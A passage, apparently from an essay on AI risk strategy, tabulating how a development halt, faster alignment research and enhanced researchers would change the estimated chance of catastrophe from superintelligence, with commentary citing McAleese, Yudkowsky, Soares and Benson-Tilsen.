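| None | 10% | 47.5% |
| The method is ready now | 13% | 46.8% |
| The researchers need 10 years of work instead of 20 | 17% | 45.8% |
| Their solution is certain to work | 10% | 45.0% |
| The yearly chance of superintelligence is 2 per cent | 40% | 39.9% |
| A halt cuts the yearly chance to 0.5 per cent for all 45 years | 80% | 30.0% |

The halt makes by far the largest difference, and it also makes the researchers' ability matter much more. Without a halt, a solution that is certain to work lowers the total risk by only 2.5 percentage points, because the researchers usually arrive too late to use it. With the halt, it lowers the risk by a further 20 percentage points, to about 10 per cent.

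Enhancement is most valuable if a halt can hold for decades and today's researchers would still fail to solve alignment in that time. If ordinary research instead lowered the danger by one percentage point a year, as McAleese guessed, a 45-year halt would bring it down from 50 per cent to 5 without any enhanced people, who could then remove at most the last 5 points. Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen are confident that today's researchers would fail, but much less confident that governments would keep up a halt for that long.
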